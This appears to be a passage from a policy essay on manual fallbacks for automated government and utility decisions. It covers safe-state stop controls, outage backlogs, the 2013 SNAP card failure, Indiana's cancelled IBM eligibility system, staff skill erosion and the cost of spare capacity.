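Article 14 of the act, in the European Commission's text, requires that reviewers be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Someone still has to work out what the safe state is. If Halloran's utility froze its whole metering system, it would prevent new shutoffs but also leave households that had just paid their debts without power. The utility needs a control that stops disconnections but lets reconnections continue.

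Other rules set out when an agency must stop using a system. Under M-25-21, a federal agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices. It must also have a plan for discontinuing a system that doesn't perform at an appropriate level, though OMB doesn't define that level. In the EU, Article 26 in the European Commission's text will require agencies to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to inform the supplier and the regulator. Neither rule requires the agency to have staff ready to take over.

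The most complete federal opt-out rule, in the 2024 memo, no longer applies. It required agencies using rights-impacting AI to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, through a prominent and easy-to-use mechanism. OMB considered this especially important where people would reasonably expect an alternative, or where its absence would limit their access to a service. The rule didn't cover AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in criminal investigations. An agency could also obtain a waiver by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or would cause undue hardship. M-25-21 keeps opt-outs only for pilots, when possible.

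An opt-out does not replace a manual fallback, because an office that can handle 50 cases by hand for people who decline the software may be unable to handle 1,000 when the software fails. But handling those 50 cases would keep some staff practiced in the manual work.

Canada comes closest to requiring a manual process. Before amendments in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case a system became unavailable. This applied only at the two highest risk levels, where a person already had to make the final decision. Departments didn't need a plan at the lower levels, where software could decide alone and staff were likely to have the least practice making decisions themselves. A system that kept running but gave wrong answers would not obviously have triggered the requirement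 either. The amendments mainly concerned transparency, accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

### When food aid cards stop working

SNAP, the US food aid programme, has a well-documented manual fallback for payments, though not for deciding who is eligible. Recipients spend their benefits with a card like a debit card. When a shop's terminal can't reach the payment system, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Manual Voucher Process* allows the cashier to fill in a paper voucher with the card number, the amount and the shop's details. The cashier phones a helpline, which checks that the account has enough money, puts a hold on the amount and issues an authorisation number. The customer and a supervisor sign the voucher, and the shop has ten days to submit it.

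This is a good design in principle, because the cashier has a clear sign that the fallback should begin, a form, a way to check the balance and a deadline for entering the sale electronically. But it depends on a helpline and on shops taking part. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Manual Voucher Transaction Requirements*, shops that normally process cards electronically may use vouchers during an outage but don't have to.

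On October 12, 2013, the cards stopped working in 17 states after the contractor, Xerox, ran a routine test of its backup systems. Xerox asked shops in Ohio to let customers spend up to $50 each until service returned, according to the Associated Press (2013). Shops in Illinois would normally have phoned a backup number for a customer's balance, but the outage had made balances unavailable there too, so customers couldn't use their cards. A cashier in Clarksdale, Mississippi, said dozens of people had to put their groceries back.

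In Louisiana, many shops ignored the emergency procedure and kept selling, storing the transactions until the connection returned. ABC News reported that one customer left with more than $700 worth of groceries. The state refused to reimburse shops for anything above a customer's balance. Louisiana DCFS's *DCFS Pursues Disqualification of SNAP Recipients Who Misused Benefits During Outage* reports that the state received details of about 12,000 transactions that exceeded the available funds. The department then tried to disqualify people it suspected of deliberate abuse, starting with the 500 worst cases. Its letters listed each person's balance and the disputed purchases, and recipients could have a hearing. These protections were sensible because someone who couldn't see her balance might have overspent by accident.

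Illinois may still have this weakness. On June 2, 2026, an outage hit the state's cards for WIC, a separate food programme for mothers and young children. County officials warned that phone verification and online files might also be unavailable, according to CBS News' *Illinois WIC EBT food assistance program outage affecting thousands of families statewide*. Appointments went ahead, and the cards were working again that afternoon.

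### Running the fallback

A system that runs normally but gives wrong answers can do harm for weeks, because its errors are harder to notice than an outage. Suppose Benning's agency doesn't notice until June 20 that overrides have jumped since it installed a new version of its income match on June 1. The agency should have decided beforehand what would count as an alarm, perhaps two hours without the software or a week in which workers override more than 5% of flags for the same reason. A named duty officer should be able to stop the system at once, without asking the vendor or a senior manager. Restarting it should require a second person's approval, because a mistaken restart would probably do more harm than a mistaken pause.

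The officer then puts pending cases into a safe default. For Benning's agency, this means cancelling reductions and closures that haven't taken effect and holding back unsent letters. If the new version caused the fault, engineers may be able to reinstall the old one, which is the easiest fallback. The old version will make the same mistakes, though, if the wage database is at fault.

Staff need forms and data they can reach without the failed system. For benefits, a nightly copy could hold each household's current payment, the date its approval ends and its contact details. Halloran's utility would need recent payments, payment plans and medical certificates. The copy shouldn't depend on the same login, network or phone line as the main system, or it may fail at the same time, as the balance check did in Illinois. A thief who got the copy could take thousands of families' financial records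 at once, so the agency should encrypt it and delete old versions.

The people who take over must have legal authority to decide. A state can't hire temporary workers to determine SNAP eligibility during an outage, because the merit staff rule still applies. Temporary workers could handle clerical tasks, leaving merit workers more time for decisions. At a utility, someone on duty must be able to cancel a shutoff and order a reconnection.

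Urgent cases should go first. Federal rules already give states seven days, instead of the usual 30, to provide food aid to applicants with almost no income or savings. Staff could identify these applicants with two or three questions at the top of a paper form. They should also look for people whose benefits are about to end, homes with medical equipment, and permits close to a legal deadline.

Once the system works again, staff have to enter the decisions they made on paper. They should use the original date and mark each case as manual, and the software shouldn't recalculate the result automatically. Otherwise, a worker could phone Benning, confirm her income and renew her benefit, and the restored system could then flag the same mismatch and propose closing her case again.

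The agency also has to review the decisions it made before anyone noticed the fault. If each record includes the software version and the data it used, staff can find every case that the new version affected between June 1 and June 20. They should start with people who have lost benefits and not wait for complaints, since most victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme never won an individual appeal. Where a closure relied on the faulty comparison, the agency could restore payments before rechecking the case.

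### How a ten-day outage becomes a 45-day problem

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications a day, and its staff can decide 300 a day without the software. These numbers are invented, but the sum works for any office:

backlog = days of outage × (applications per day − manual decisions per day)

If 1,000 applications arrive each day and staff can decide 300 by hand, a ten-day outage leaves 7,000 waiting. When the software returns, the agency can decide 1,200 a day, but 1,000 new applications still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and takes 35 days to clear.

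| Manual decisions per day | Decisions per day afterwards | Waiting after ten days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 7,000 | 35 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 300 | 1,100 | 7,000 | 70 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 7,000 | Never |

Spare capacity after an outage matters as much as capacity during it. An agency that has cut its staff to the number needed on a normal day with the software working cannot catch up without overtime or extra help. If entering the paper decisions also reduced the agency's output from 1,200 to 1,150 a day, clearing the backlog would take about 47 days.

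The order in which staff process applications affects how long each person waits. If they always take the oldest application first, nobody waits much more than a week, although the backlog lasts until day 45. If they decide each day's new applications first and use the remaining time for the backlog, some people who applied during the outage will wait more than a month. A manager might be tempted to do this because the agency would decide most new cases on the day they arrived, which would make its daily figures look good.

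Strict order of arrival isn't ideal either, because a week is too long for someone with no food. If a fifth of applicants are in urgent need, staff could decide all 200 of those cases on the day they arrive and still have time for 100 others. The backlog would be the same size, but the people in it would be better able to wait.

### Safe defaults for benefits, shutoffs and permits

For someone who already receives benefits, the safest default is usually to keep paying the last amount. Suppose the 7,000 pending cases were all renewals worth $300 a month, and a tenth of the households no longer qualified. Paying everyone for one extra month would send $210,000 to ineligible households, while stopping all payments would leave 6,300 eligible households without aid.

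This default is harder to apply to SNAP, because benefits normally can't continue after the approved period ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government let states extend those periods. A state would need similar permission for a long outage, and should find out how to get it before an outage leaves 7,000 renewals waiting.

New applicants have no earlier payment to continue, so the nearest equivalent is a provisional grant that the agency checks later. States can already do something similar for the most urgent SNAP applications by confirming the applicant's identity, paying the first benefits and verifying most other facts afterwards. Extending that approach to all applicants would get food to people faster, but some would later face a debt or lose the aid, so the agency should explain that risk clearly when it pays.

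Utilities have an easier choice because they can hold all shutoffs for unpaid bills while the billing system is unreliable. The order for Halloran's home should also expire unless an employee confirms it on the day of the shutoff, because a command already sent by the billing system could still switch off her meter after that system fails. This default wouldn't suit a wildfire shutoff, where keeping the line live may be more dangerous than cutting the power.

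In 2016, after many people had complained of implausibly high water bills, DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped disconnecting customers who disputed their charges. It later held back tens of thousands of bills so that staff could check them. Customers kept their water while the county tried to establish what they owed, but the moratorium lasted for years. A long hold on shutoffs can let customers' debts grow. If Halloran paid nothing for a year and used $5 of electricity a day, her $412 debt would grow by $1,825. During a hold, a utility should therefore keep sending bills it can verify and accepting payments, and it should offer a realistic payment plan before lifting the hold.

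Permits have no such obvious default. If the city approves Rudd's plans unread, a future tenant may have no way out of the bedroom in a fire. If it refuses them, he has to start again for reasons unrelated to his drawings. Waiting costs him rent and may not keep the decision open. In California, if a city hasn't approved or refused a complete application for a flat like Rudd's within 60 days, the law treats it as approved. An application that was 30 days old when a ten-day outage began, then waited 35 days in the backlog, would pass that limit before anyone had checked the window.

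Deadlines like this protect applicants from slow officials, and an agency that could suspend the deadlines whenever its software failed would have less reason to fix the software. But they also mean that an unsafe building can be approved because its application waited too long in a queue. During an outage, a permit office should therefore sort applications by legal deadline as well as by age. It can ask applicants to agree to a short extension, borrow plan checkers from a neighbouring city, and have its own staff focus on fire safety and structural items that an inspector couldn't easily check later.

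### Indiana returns to caseworkers

A fallback may have to last much longer than ten days if the system itself turns out to be a bad idea. In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with IBM to modernise how it decided eligibility for food aid, cash assistance and Medicaid. About 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor. The new system launched in October 2007 and eventually reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. Families there dealt with whichever call-centre worker was free instead of a caseworker who knew them.

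*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared counties that switched systems at different times. One year after a county switched, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid. The people who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier, so the system wasn't simply removing those who had never needed help.

Indiana cancelled the contract in October 2009. From 2010, it introduced what it called a hybrid system, which brought back local caseworkers and face-to-face contact but kept call centres and electronic documents. This was probably easier because a third of the counties had never switched, so the state still had offices that knew how to do the work and could serve as a working example.

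Wu and Meyer found that much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state dropped the automated system. Some families may have given up on a programme that had wrongly turned them away, or may not have known that it had changed. The state and IBM also spent about a decade in court over who was to blame. An agency signing such a contract should secure the right to take back its data, forms and trained staff quickly, and should keep at least one office using the manual process until the new system has proved reliable.

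### Whether staff can still do the work

The manual capacity of 300 a day depends on staff remembering how to decide a case without software. Studies of other occupations suggest that they may forget, and that the skills they lose are the less obvious ones.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If caseworkers are similar, they would still remember how to fill in a form but might struggle to notice that two payslips were inconsistent.

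There is also some evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using AI to help find growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Still, the "after" period covered only a few months, so any loss of skill happened quickly.

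The closest case to a benefits office is an accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. Employees had relied for years on software that automated the accounting for clients' fixed assets. When the firm stopped using it, the employees found they no longer understood parts of the work well enough to do it themselves. They hadn't noticed the loss, because the software had kept producing acceptable results.

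No published study seems to have measured how quickly eligibility workers or plan checkers lose these skills. The loss could be smaller than in the accounting firm, because many of them still handle unusual cases by hand. It could also be worse in offices where experienced staff leave and their replacements, having worked only with the software, never learned the skills.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. If the agency with 1,000 applications a day sent a random 5% to staff without the software's output, the 30 or so workers in its manual team would each decide about eight such cases a week. The agency could also compare their decisions with the software's to detect faults early. Once or twice a year, it should rehearse a full outage with the network disconnected and real paper forms. The 2013 card failure shows why it should run this test at a quiet time and have a way to reverse it.

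### Paying for spare capacity

If each worker decides ten cases a day, a manual capacity of 300 cases a day requires 30 people, who would cost $2.4 million a year at $80,000 each. Keeping them idle between outages would be hard to defend, especially with the states' share of SNAP's administrative costs set to rise to 75% from October 1, 2026. Many state agencies already have too few workers for an ordinary day. Crystal FitzSimons of the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, says in CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* that many have application backlogs.

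But the 30 people could normally phone claimants about mismatches, handle appeals and recheck samples of closed cases, then switch to manual decisions during an outage. Keeping them available would then require only some training and postponing their usual work during outages. A manager under budget pressure may still cut the team because the software works on most days and the savings are immediate, while the harm won't appear until the next failure.

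Adding staff only for outages is much harder to justify. Another 30 workers would double manual capacity to 600 cases a day and reduce the backlog after a ten-day outage from 7,000 people to 4,000. If such an outage happened every five years, the extra workers would cost $12 million between outages, or $4,000 for each person they kept out of the backlog. Giving each of those 3,000 people a provisional $300 would cost $900,000, even if all of them turned out to be ineligible.

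Where a safe default exists, it is therefore usually better value than a large reserve of staff. Halloran's utility can pause shutoffs with hardly any extra employees, but it needs people who can reconnect homes by hand. A benefits agency can keep paying existing recipients and use its manual team for new applicants. A permit office has no default that would protect Rudd's future tenant, so it has the strongest reason to keep people who can read a set of drawings without the system's help.
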